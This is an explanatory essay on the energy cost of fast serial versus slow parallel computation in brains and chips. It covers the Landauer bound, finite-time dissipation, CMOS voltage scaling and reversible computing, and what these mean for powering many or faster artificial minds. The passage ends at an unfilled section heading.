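# The energy cost of fast serial and slow parallel computation, and whether it limits artificial minds

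## Energy, power and speed in brains and computers

Anything that computes uses energy and gives off heat. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb, using a vast number of slow components working at the same time. Computer chips have components roughly a million times faster, and a chip generally uses more energy per operation the faster it runs.

These facts bear on a dispute about whether the energy supply would prevent, or at least limit, human-level AI or *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. All living human brains together use only about one percent of the power that civilisation uses, so there is already at least one way to run eight billion minds on relatively little power. Whether electronics can match this, and at what speed, requires more analysis.

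### Units of energy and computation

A joule is a unit of energy, about the amount needed to lift a 100-gram apple by one metre. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is used, and equals one joule per second. A 20-watt brain therefore uses 20 joules every second, or about 1.7 million joules a day. A chip that finishes a job in half the time at twice the power uses the same energy, so its owner needs a bigger power supply but pays no more for the electricity.

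An operation is one elementary step of a computation. For AI the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the corresponding rate. One identity connects all of these quantities:

power = operations per second × energy per operation

Operations per joule, the standard measure of efficiency, is the inverse of energy per operation. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 1,000 watts performs 10¹² operations per joule, so each operation uses 10⁻¹² joules. These figures vary so widely that people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

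A brain's basic component is the neuron, or nerve cell. It signals by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second and travel along a thin fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. A neuron may receive signals through thousands of synapses, and whether it fires depends on those signals.

It is much less clear what should count as one operation in a brain. In a 2000 foreword to John von Neumann's *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland counted synapse activations. They assumed about 10¹⁴ synapses, each active perhaps 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. Counting the spikes of some 80 billion neurons at the same rate gives a total about a thousand times smaller. The rate is also open to question. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022),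 an essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, puts the average synapse's rate at about one activation every two seconds, which would cut the Churchlands' total two-hundredfold. These uncertainties carry over to any figure for the brain's operations per joule.

### Serial and parallel, latency and throughput

A computation is serial when its steps happen one after another, each using the result of the one before. It is parallel when many steps happen at the same time on separate hardware. Latency is the time one chain of steps takes to finish, and throughput is the total work finished per second.

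MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance Measures* (2017), a lecture from an undergraduate course on computer design, explains latency and throughput with laundry. A washer takes 30 minutes per load and a dryer takes 60, so one load has a latency of 90 minutes. Someone who waits for each load to dry before starting the next wash gets a throughput of one load every 90 minutes. Washing the next load while the previous one dries raises the throughput to one load an hour, but it also raises the latency to 120 minutes because each load has to wait for the dryer. Adding a second dryer raises the throughput to one load every 30 minutes and returns the latency to 90 minutes.

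None of these arrangements finishes a single load in under 90 minutes. A laundromat with a thousand washers and two thousand dryers would have enormous throughput but the same latency, because each load has to be washed before it can be dried. Getting one shirt clean in half an hour would require faster machines.

Chip designers face the same choice. The chip company NVIDIA explains in its programming guide that a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, runs each sequence of operations as fast as possible and handles a few tens of sequences at once. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, handles thousands at once. Each sequence runs more slowly, but total throughput is much greater.

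### How fast neurons and chips are

A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, and very few neurons come near that rate. The mossy fibres that carry sensory signals into the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, are among the fastest. In *Presynaptic ATP Decreases During Physiological‐Like Activity in Neurons Tuned for High‐Frequency Transmission*, Straub, Kunstmann and colleagues (2025) give rates of up to 1,000 spikes per second for these fibres in mice and cats. Maximum rates are lower in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* reports recordings from a fast-firing type of inhibitory neuron in slices of living tissue. The human neurons reached a mean rate of at most 338 spikes per second, or 453 when calculated from the shortest gaps between spikes. The monkey neurons were somewhat faster,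 at 450 and 611.

Spikes also take time to travel, which limits the flow of information in the nervous system (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001, *Increased Conduction Velocity as a Result of Myelination*). They travel at 50 to 100 metres per second along axons sheathed in myelin, a fatty insulator, and at 1 metre per second or less along axons without it, according to *Propagation speed of action potential*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database.

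The often-quoted 100 metres per second is a poor guide to signal speeds inside the brain. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* cites 27 metres per second as the top speed reported for cortical axons in monkeys. It also calculates that a signal would need to travel at 30 metres per second to cover the longest fibres in a human brain, about 15 centimetres, in 5 milliseconds. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the speed directly in 17 patients who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. The team found mostly slow connections and a few very fast ones along four major bundles of fibres.

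A chip's transistors, the tiny electrical switches that do the computing, are timed by a clock that ticks about a billion times a second, and signals cross its wires at about half the speed of light. Cannell observes that both figures are about a million times the brain's best, so an electrical signal travels about as far in a billionth of a second as the brain's fastest spike does in a thousandth. The spike covers 10 centimetres in that time, which is most of the way across a brain. Distance alone would therefore not stop an electronic machine the size of a brain from keeping its parts in step at roughly a million times the brain's pace.

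That factor of a million compares individual components, though, and doesn't carry over directly to thoughts. When a neuron fires or fails to fire, it has combined the input from thousands of synapses at once. A processor that works through those inputs in sequence, fetching each number from memory, needs many clock cycles to combine them.

### Von Neumann's comparison

John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most computers still follow, compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and early transistors of the 1950s in *The Computer & the Brain*. He treated the neuron as a digital component, at least to a first approximation, because it either fires or does not. He wrote the book for lectures at Yale that cancer prevented him from giving, and the unfinished manuscript came out the year after his death.

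Von Neumann measured a component's speed by how soon it is ready to act again, rather than how quickly it reacts. A neuron responds to an incoming spike within a few ten-thousandths of a second but then needs about 0.015 seconds to recover fully. That would allow only 67 full-strength responses a second, fewer than the fastest cortical neurons manage, but an error of this size hardly matters when brains and computers differ by many orders of magnitude.

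| | Neuron | Tube or transistor, 1950s | Which leads, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until ready again | about 10⁻² s | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ s | artificial, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Volume per component | about 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | neuron, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per component | about 10⁻⁹ W | 5 to 10 W (tube), 0.1 W (transistor) | neuron, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

The neuron's power figure is 10 watts, his value for the whole brain, divided by 10¹⁰ neurons. Both numbers are a little low by current estimates, but the errors partly cancel.

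Von Neumann then divided the neuron's advantage in size and power by its disadvantage in speed, and concluded that neurons performed about 10⁴ times as many actions per joule. His component figures roughly agree. A neuron that draws 10⁻⁹ watts and acts every hundredth of a second uses 10⁻¹¹ joules per action, while a transistor of his day used between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ joules. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), an essay that also draws on his posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, reports an even wider gap, with the equivalent of 10⁻¹⁰ joules for the neuron and 10⁻⁵ for the artificial component.

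He concluded from these ratios that natural components suit a machine with many slow parts, and artificial ones suit a machine with fewer, faster parts. Hence "large and efficient natural automata are likely to be highly parallel", while artificial ones would tend to do one thing at a time. The claim about brains has held up well, but the claim about machines, which was right for decades, is now out of date, at least for AI, since a GPU is a highly parallel device built from very fast parts. The speed gap has also widened. In 2000 the Churchlands already put it near 10⁷, comparing a neuron at 100 cycles per second with a desktop computer at a billion.

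The brain's slowness also limits how many reasoning steps it can take in sequence. Ray Kurzweil's foreword to the 2012 edition gives the example of a baseball fielder who decides in a fraction of a second where to throw. At around a hundred steps per second, the brain has time for at most a few dozen steps, so it has to work in parallel. Imprecision also favors parallel work, because errors grow over a long series of steps. Von Neumann calculated that 425 successive operations that each enlarge an error by 5 percent will enlarge it a billionfold, and neurons represent quantities to within only about 1 percent.

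Von Neumann added that serial and parallel operation can't always replace each other. Some steps need the results of earlier steps, so extra hardware can't let them run at the same time. Converting parallel operation to serial requires memory, because the machine has to store early results while it works on later ones. The two also differ in energy use. According to *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (2021), an ideal serial computer that must meet a fixed deadline needs more and more energy per operation as the problem grows, whereas an ideal parallel computer can stay near the *Landauer bound*, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release.

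### Existence, number and speed

In their foreword, the Churchlands project that an electronic duplicate of someone's brain, copied synapse for synapse, would run about a million times faster than the original because its parts are electronic. It would get through a year's train of thought in thirty seconds. The arithmetic is right, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. But the Churchlands give no power figure for this machine, and without one it is hard to say whether anyone could run it.

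People often conflate three questions about energy and artificial minds: whether the available power could run a machine mind at all, how many such minds it could run, and how fast each could think. Simple algebra can separate these questions. Suppose a mind needs *R* operations per second to think at human pace, and the hardware uses *E* joules per operation.

One such mind draws *R* × *E* watts. If *R* is 10¹⁵ and *E* is 10⁻¹² (round numbers, for illustration only), it draws a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. As far as energy is concerned, the mind can exist if someone can supply that much power. The brain shows that biological hardware can run a mind on 20 watts.

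The number of minds that could run is the available power divided by *R* × *E*. On the same figures, a megawatt (a million watts) would support a thousand of them. The minds can run independently, so the power needed grows in proportion to their number.

Speeding up one mind is harder than running many copies. A mind that thinks *s* times faster than a human needs *s* × *R* operations per second. If *E* stayed the same, a thousandfold speed-up would take the same megawatt as a thousand copies, but faster operation tends to raise *E*. Latency also matters because a train of thought is at least partly serial. The hardware has to finish each step a thousand times sooner, and adding more hardware may not achieve that.

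Cannell gives an example in which running many copies of a mind is much easier than speeding one up. He estimates that a single GPU of 2021 had enough throughput to run a brain-sized network at the brain's own speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Running even one such mind would therefore take about a thousand GPUs. Those GPUs could run a thousand copies side by side, though moving the data would use far more energy per mind than a brain does. Making one copy think a thousand times faster on the same GPUs would be a different engineering problem, because every step would have to wait for signals to pass between the chips.

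## Why faster operations must waste more energy

A computer gives off heat for two fundamental reasons. Erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat, however efficient the computer is. Finishing an operation in a limited time releases extra heat, which increases as the time gets shorter.

### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

The minimum for erasure comes from counting states. Entropy, the physical measure of disorder, depends on *W*, the number of microscopic arrangements a system could be in:

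S = k ln W

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln is the natural logarithm. A one-bit memory has two distinguishable states, one for 0 and one for 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it held before. This reduces the number of states the memory could be in from two to one, so its entropy falls by *k* ln 2.

Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. They gain it by absorbing heat, and the gain equals the heat divided by the temperature *T*, so the heat must be at least kT ln 2. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived this minimum, called the Landauer bound, in 1961. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

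If a machine had a separate record that the bit was 1, it could in principle flip the bit to 0 without releasing any heat. Erasure requires energy because a single procedure has to bring both possible states to the same result. Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that the laws of motion never merge two states of an isolated system into one, so some difference between an old 0 and an old 1 has to survive somewhere. If that difference isn't elsewhere in the computer's memory, it is in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

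### Why the bound takes forever to reach

Physicists have tested the bound with very simple memories. In one kind, a laser holds a microscopic bead, suspended in water, in one of two neighbouring dips. The left dip stands for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, the experimenter lowers the barrier between the dips, tilts the trap until the bead is on the left, and raises the barrier again.

Water resists a moving bead with a force proportional to its speed. If the bead covers a distance L in a time τ, its speed is L/τ and the drag is γL/τ, where γ is the drag coefficient. Force times distance gives the energy lost to drag, γL²/τ. Moving the bead twice as fast doubles the loss, and only an infinitely slow move avoids it.

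Other hardware has other kinds of friction, but the best possible procedure gives the same dependence on time. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, the journal version of the 2021 preprint *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing*, write the energy cost of one irreversible bit operation as

energy per operation = kT ln 2 + a/τ

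The constant *a*, in joule-seconds, depends on the device. For the bead it would be roughly γL². Earlier theoretical work had derived the 1/τ form for a wide range of systems, at both slow and fast speeds, provided the operation is driven in the least wasteful way.

### Serial and parallel machines with a deadline

Suppose a problem needs *N* operations and the answer is due within a time *D*. A serial machine has one processor, so each operation gets only D/N. Putting that in place of τ gives

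serial energy per operation = kT ln 2 + aN/D

A bigger problem means a faster processor, and so more energy for every operation. An ideal parallel machine has a processor for each operation, and each processor can take the whole time *D*:

parallel energy per operation = kT ln 2 + a/D

The result no longer depends on *N*, the size of the problem. If each processor handles ten operations instead of one, the a/D term becomes ten times larger, but it still doesn't depend on *N*.

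Multiplying by *N* gives the total energy. For the serial machine this is N kT ln 2 + aN²/D, and at any practical speed the second term is much larger than the first. The largest problem the serial machine can solve with energy *E* is therefore about √(ED/a). For the parallel machine, the largest problem is *E* divided by a constant. With a hundred times the energy, the serial machine can solve a problem ten times as large, and the parallel machine can solve one a hundred times as large.

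Konopik and colleagues calculated *a* from Intel's Xeon Phi, a processor with 60 cores and a clock rate of 1.09 billion cycles a second. It uses 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules for an operation on 32 bits, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per bit. Dividing the energy per bit by the clock rate gives an *a* of about 10⁻²⁰ joule-seconds. The table applies that value at three speeds, at the chip's working temperature of 330 kelvin. The last two columns are for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ bit operations per second in total.

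| Speed of each processor | Energy per bit operation | Multiple of the Landauer bound | Processors needed | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 4 | 10¹⁵ | 13 microwatts |
| 1 kHz | 10⁻¹⁷ J | 3,200 | 10¹² | 10 milliwatts |
| 1 GHz | 10⁻¹¹ J | 3.2 billion | 10⁶ | 10 kilowatts |

All three machines have the same throughput. The slowest uses almost a billionth of the power of the fastest, but it needs a billion times as many processors. It would also take more than a quarter of an hour to run a chain of a thousand dependent steps, which the fastest would finish in a millionth of a second.

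The parallel design avoids the growth in energy per operation, but only by adding processors. With 100 joules and one second, a serial machine with this *a* could perform about 10¹¹ bit operations. An ideal parallel machine could perform nearly 10²², but it would need nearly 10²² processors. *Parallel computers are fundamentally more energy efficient than serial computers*, the same team's summary for general readers, explains that the number of cores must grow in step with the problem, rather than stay fixed at ten or a thousand.

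### How small the speed penalty could be

The theory allows values of *a* other than the Xeon Phi's. In experiments with optical traps, which use beads like the one described above, *a* is about 2kT joule-seconds, or 8 × 10⁻²¹ at room temperature. Konopik and colleagues print a figure ten times smaller, apparently by mistake. The lowest measured value they know of is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁹ joule-seconds, at about 1 kelvin, from a memory made of molecular nanomagnets, which are single molecules that each behave as a tiny magnet.

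They suggest that quantum mechanics may set the lowest possible value at Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, though they know of no proposed device that would reach it. Dividing the Landauer bound by *a* gives the speed at which the cost of haste equals the cost of erasure:

| System | *a*, in joule-seconds | Temperature | Operations per second at which the two costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
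| Xeon Phi | 10⁻²⁰ | 330 K | 0.3 |
| Bead in an optical trap | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | room | 0.35 |
| Molecular nanomagnet | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1 K | 900,000 |
| Planck's constant | 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 1 K | 14 billion |
| Planck's constant | 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | room | 4 trillion |

At room temperature, a device near the Planck value could run thousands of times faster than today's chips before speed added much to its energy use. The extra energy needed for speed today is therefore mostly due to the limitations of current devices.

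Cold hardware needs a refrigerator, which also uses energy. Even an ideal one uses about 300 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 1 kelvin to room temperature. This exactly cancels the benefit of a lower *T* in the Landauer bound, so cooling doesn't lower the minimum total energy. The nanomagnets would still keep their advantage in speed, because even with the refrigerator's energy included, their *a* would be some three million times smaller than the Xeon Phi's.

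The same arithmetic applies to the superconducting memory bit described in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026). The bit works at −269°C, and flipping it takes an estimated five times the minimum energy at that temperature. With ideal refrigeration, the total including cooling would be about five times the room-temperature minimum. Real refrigerators are much less efficient, so the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over ordinary chips shrinks considerably.

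### Problems that are only partly parallel

Few real problems split perfectly into independent pieces. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the standard account of this in 1967. If a fraction *s* of the work is serial and the remaining fraction *p* can spread over *n* processors, then

speed-up from parallel hardware = 1 / (s + p/n)

The speed-up over a single processor of the same kind never exceeds 1/*s*, however large *n* becomes. A job that is 1 percent serial can therefore run at most a hundred times faster.

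Amdahl's law assumes that each processor runs at a fixed speed. Konopik and colleagues let the speed of the serial part vary, and asked how to divide the available time so as to use the least energy. With one processor for each parallel operation, the answer is

energy per operation = kT ln 2 + (a/D)(s√N + √p)²

This reduces to the parallel formula when *s* is 0 and to the serial formula when *p* is 0. Even if *s* is only 1 percent, the serial part accounts for most of the energy once the problem has more than about 10,000 operations. With the same *s* and the Xeon Phi's *a*, a problem of 10¹² operations due in one second uses about 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is a ten-thousandth of the energy a purely serial machine would use, but nearly a hundred million times the energy needed if the whole problem were parallel.

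The best schedule gives 99.99 percent of the time to the 1 percent of operations that are serial, so that they can run as slowly as possible. A vast number of processors do the other 99 percent in the remaining ten-thousandth of a second.

Parallel machines also do extra work that a serial machine avoids, such as handing out data and collecting results. With a fixed deadline and no spare processors, this overhead increases energy use because there are more operations and less time for each. If the overhead equals *r* times the original work, the energy needed for erasure rises by a factor of 1 + *r*, and the energy wasted by operating in finite time rises by a factor of (1 + *r*)². Overhead equal to the original work doubles the first and quadruples the second.

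Konopik and colleagues tried overheads of up to fifty times the original work, and the parallel machine still used less energy on large enough problems. It keeps this advantage as long as the overhead grows more slowly than the number of processors to the power 3/2. A program in which every processor sends a message to every other does not meet this condition, because the message count grows as the square of the number of processors.

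They also accounted for two other ways real hardware uses energy. Transistors leak current even when they are not switching, and under the team's assumptions this adds the same amount of energy to every operation on either kind of machine. Idle processors need memory, storage and network equipment that draws power all the time, which makes a highly parallel machine wasteful for small jobs but matters little for large ones.

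### How well the formula fits real chips

The Xeon Phi's *a* comes from one chip at one clock speed, so it can't show how energy use varies with speed. The 1 Hz row in the first table is an extrapolation from it across nine orders of magnitude. The measurement also leaves out moving data to and from memory, which takes more energy than the arithmetic.

More seriously, ordinary chips don't lose energy the way the formula assumes. A chip represents a 1 by charging a tiny stretch of circuit to a voltage *V*, which stores ½*CV*² of energy, where *C* is the circuit's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt). The computer scientist Michael Frank (2005) points out that standard transistor circuits turn this energy into heat whenever the voltage changes. They connect the circuit abruptly to a supply at a different voltage, and the resulting rush of current wastes the same amount of energy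 whether the next switch comes a nanosecond or a second later.

Slowing such a chip at a constant voltage therefore saves no energy per switch, but a slower clock permits a lower voltage, which does. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock speed, the energy falls as the square of the voltage, or as 1/τ², which is steeper than the formula's 1/τ. This fits a result from Konopik and colleagues, who relax the limit on overhead from the power 3/2 to 5/3 for present electronic computers, since losses that vary as 1/τ² give exactly 5/3.

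But designers can lower the voltage only so far before transistors stop switching reliably. Once the voltage reaches that limit, slowing the clock further only gives current more time to leak during each operation. A real Xeon Phi running at 1 Hz would use far more than 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation.

So the first table describes an ideal device that happens to match the Xeon Phi at 1 GHz. The general formula is more reliable, as a minimum for any irreversible device with a given value of *a*. It supports the claims that speed always takes some extra energy and that many slow processors can in principle use far less energy than one fast one. It doesn't show how much extra energy speed must take in electronics.

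### Reversible computing

The Landauer bound applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND loses information because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of energy, and Landauer corrected him.

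Reversible computing avoids the loss by using only operations that a machine can run backwards. Lloyd describes one such operation, the Toffoli gate, which is enough to build any computation. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and those inputs are kept along with the result.

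Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) reports that Landauer thought the idea was a dead end because keeping every input soon fills the memory. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. The machine runs the computation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns the working memory to its original state without erasing anything. This takes about twice as long. Bennett later showed how to trade extra time against extra memory.

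In the finite-time formula, reversible logic removes the kT ln 2 term but leaves a/τ. For a device like the Xeon Phi at 1 GHz, that would save one part in three billion of the energy. Reversible logic is attractive in practice because it could save much more by recovering the signal energy, ½CV², that ordinary chips waste.

A circuit can recover most of that energy if its voltage rises and falls gradually. Charging it over a time τ takes a current of CV/τ, and that current produces heat of RC²V²/τ in a resistance R. This loss has the form a/τ, so here the formula does describe the hardware. The technique, called adiabatic switching, needs reversible logic because overwriting old values brings back the abrupt jump in voltage. Frank estimates in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* that each overwrite typically wastes about the whole signal energy. A reversible circuit can instead undo the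 step and return the charge to the supply.

Halving the clock speed halves the energy per operation and cuts each chip's power to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a reversible-computing researcher, explained to FirstPrinciples that twice as many chips then give the original throughput for half the power. Ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed would use a tenth of the power. Using more, slower chips suits AI work that splits into parallel pieces, but at a tenth of the speed every chain of dependent steps takes ten times as long.

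Leakage limits how much energy slower operation can save. If a circuit leaks power λ, each operation loses a/τ to friction and λτ to leakage. The total loss is lowest, at 2√(aλ), when the two are equal, and slowing down further increases it. Cutting leakage a hundredfold lowers this minimum only tenfold. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) estimated that energy-recovering circuits would use about a tenth of the usual switching energy with leaky transistors, and perhaps as little as a ten-thousandth with emerging low-leakage ones.

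Losing no heat at all is much harder, even in theory. Brittain, Jones and Ouldridge (2021), in *What would it take to build a thermodynamically reversible Universal Turing machine?*, designed a molecular computer that could in principle run any program, with dissipation approaching zero as it runs ever more slowly. Changing concentrations of fuel molecules drive each step. Controlling those changes also takes energy, so the design spreads that energy over many computers that share the same fuel and work on different problems. Some of them finish early, and the control cycle then keeps running for fewer and fewer machines. Depending on how widely the finishing times vary, the control energy per answer may never fall to zero. Brittain and colleagues also judge the chemistry far too intricate to build at present.

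### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Engineers at MIT built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s, and Frank joined them as a doctoral student. Interest faded because conventional chips were improving so quickly. The most prominent current effort is Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded in 2021 and where Frank is now senior scientist.

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip resonator, a power supply whose voltage swings up and down. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. A few months earlier, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* (Kahn, 2025) had reported a 50 percent saving.

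The two figures probably refer to different things. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times report, says that a conventional circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as Ice River's adder and 1.77 times as much as a simple array of capacitors. Those ratios imply savings of 29 and 44 percent. Simulations had predicted a ratio of 2, or a saving of 50 percent. The adder is the fairer test because it computes something.

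Ice River handles data at 500 MHz, so it isn't especially slow, but its logic consists only of adders and shift registers, which move bits along a line. Earley told the trade publication eeNews Europe that the team deliberately kept the logic simple and put most of its effort into the resonator. The second chip is meant to compete on performance, power and area. FirstPrinciples reports a target of 2027 or 2028 for a competitive product and a theoretical gain of up to 4,000-fold.

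In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept, and the news list on Vaire's website had no newer chip in late November. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. He said that cool-running chips can sit closer together to make up for their slowness, but that the extra chips cost money. A 30 percent saving on an adder is evidence that the method works in silicon, but it is still very far from a thousandfold saving on a processor.

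### Lloyd's limit on total speed

Lloyd derived a limit that treats serial and parallel machines alike. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* above its lowest state needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ operations per second

One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², which would allow about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Ordinary computers fall far short because nearly all of that energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to represent a single bit.

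Spreading the energy over more logic gates doesn't raise this total rate. If *N* gates share the energy equally, each has E/N and runs at 1/N of the full rate, so the sum stays the same. Choosing between a few fast gates and many slow ones therefore affects only which problems the machine suits. In Konopik and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, the same choice can change the energy a computation uses by many orders of magnitude.

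The results are compatible because they concern different energies. Lloyd's *E* is the energy present in the gates while they work, which a reversible machine could keep and reuse. The energy lost by operating in finite time turns into heat, and the machine can't reuse it. Similarly, a flywheel must contain a certain amount of energy to spin at a given speed, but it needs new energy only to replace what it loses to friction.

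At present speeds, only the heat matters. By Lloyd's limit, a gate that switches a billion times a second must contain at least 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, about 17,000 times less than the Landauer bound at room temperature. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* combines the two limits to estimate the minimum time for an operation that uses only kT ln 2. At room temperature this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, or 17 trillion operations per second, which is thousands of times faster than any processor's clock.

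## Energy per operation in computer chips since the 1940s

ENIAC, an American computer that began work in 1945, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, drew about 150 kilowatts and could do 5,000 additions a second. Each addition used about 30 joules, enough to lift one kilogram three metres. A modern AI chip uses less than a trillionth of a joule for each addition or multiplication.

Chips also became far faster over those eighty years. Running a given circuit faster takes more energy per operation, but a smaller circuit can be both faster and more efficient than a larger one. For several decades, engineers could rely on getting both improvements at once.

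### What a switch costs

Almost every chip made since the 1980s uses CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor). A CMOS logic gate has one set of transistors that connects its output to the power supply, making it a 1, and another set that connects it to ground, making it a 0. Only one set conducts at a time, so ideally current flows only when the output changes.

The output has a capacitance *C*, which comes from the wire it feeds and the transistors that wire connects to. Charging the output to a voltage *V* stores ½*CV*² and turns another ½*CV*² into heat in the transistors that the current passes through. The stored energy also becomes heat when the output returns to 0, so charging and discharging the output once uses *CV*². For a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads at 0.7 volts, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, more than 100,000 times the Landauer bound.

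Pedram (1996), in *Power Minimization in IC Design*, gives the standard formula for the power that goes into switching:

power = ½*CV*² × transitions per clock cycle × clock frequency

Voltage is the most useful of these quantities to reduce because switching power is proportional to its square. Halving the voltage cuts the whole chip's switching power to a quarter.

The drawback is speed. A transistor conducts well only when the voltage on its control terminal exceeds a threshold, *Vt*. In the fairly large transistors of the early 1990s, the current grew roughly as the square of the excess voltage. Since the gate has to move a charge of *CV* with that current, its delay is proportional to

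*V* / (*V* − *Vt*)²

The table applies this formula to a circuit with a threshold of 0.6 volts, a value chosen for illustration.

| Supply voltage | Energy per switch, relative to 5 V | Delay, relative to 5 V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 1 | 1 |
| 2.9 V | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| 2 V | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| 1 V | 0.04 | 24 |
| 0.8 V | 0.026 | 77 |

Lowering a circuit's supply voltage from 5 to 2.9 volts saves two-thirds of the energy and roughly halves the speed, but lowering it from 1 to 0.8 volts saves only about a third of the energy and makes the circuit three times slower.

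By the same relation, if the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock frequency, the energy per operation rises as the square of the frequency and the power as its cube. A clock 20 percent faster then uses 73 percent more power, and a clock twice as fast uses eight times as much.

The cube is only a rule of thumb. In smaller transistors at high voltage, the delay hardly depends on the voltage. In *Optimizing Power Using Transformations*, Chandrakasan, Potkonjak and colleagues (1995) mention a design that used 60 percent less power at 3.3 volts than at 5, with very little loss of speed. Raising the voltage of such a chip would still bring the full increase in energy use, but very little extra speed.

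### Two slow circuits in place of one fast one

In 1992 Anantha Chandrakasan, Samuel Sheng and Robert Brodersen, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how parallel hardware can exploit this trade. The example in their paper *Low-Power CMOS Digital Design* was a small circuit that adds two numbers and compares the sum with a third. At 5 volts, it was just fast enough for its job. They then designed a version with two copies and sent alternate inputs to each. Each copy had twice as long for every calculation, so it could run at 2.9 volts. Relative to the original,

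power = 2.15 × ½ × (2.9/5)² = 0.36

The factor of 2.15 is the increase in capacitance. Two copies of the circuit have twice the capacitance of one, and the wiring that distributes inputs and collects results adds the remaining 0.15. The factor of ½ is the halved clock rate. Together, the two copies do the same work per second as the original using 36 percent of the power.

A second design used pipelining, which works like the washer and dryer described earlier. A small memory between the adder and the comparator lets the adder start on the next pair of numbers while the comparator finishes with the last. Each half then has a full clock cycle to itself and can run more slowly. Vesterbacka, in *Low Power Electronics*, a set of lecture slides, compares the options:

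| Design | Supply voltage | Chip area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 V | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies in parallel | 2.9 V | 3.4 | 0.36 |
| Pipelined | 2.9 V | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| Pipelined and parallel | 2 V | 3.7 | 0.2 |

Throughput is the same in every row, but latency varies. With two copies at 2.9 volts, each answer takes twice as long. The delay is harmless when the inputs are independent, as with successive pieces of a video, but it is a problem when each calculation needs the result of the one before.

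Chandrakasan and colleagues' 1995 paper works through a case of this kind, a filter that computes each output from the latest input and the previous output:

Yₙ = Xₙ + A·Yₙ₋₁

Two copies of this circuit can't simply take turns, because each would have to wait for the other. But substituting the formula into itself gives

Yₙ = Xₙ + A·Xₙ₋₁ + A²·Yₙ₋₂

The circuit can now work on two outputs at once, using only results from two steps back. Two outputs take three multiplications and three additions instead of two of each, but at 2.9 volts the power still falls by about half.

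Power is lowest when the circuit handles three outputs at a time. With more than three, the extra arithmetic uses more energy than the lower voltage saves.

Their other example was a transform used in image compression. An efficient method computes it with 54 multiplications and 462 additions, while the fastest possible method needs 4,096 of each. The fastest method shortens the longest chain of dependent steps from 11 to 7, which allows the supply voltage to drop from 5 volts to 3.25, but it uses more than twenty times as much power. Breaking up a serial computation can therefore save or waste energy, depending on how much extra work it creates.

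### Where the saving runs out

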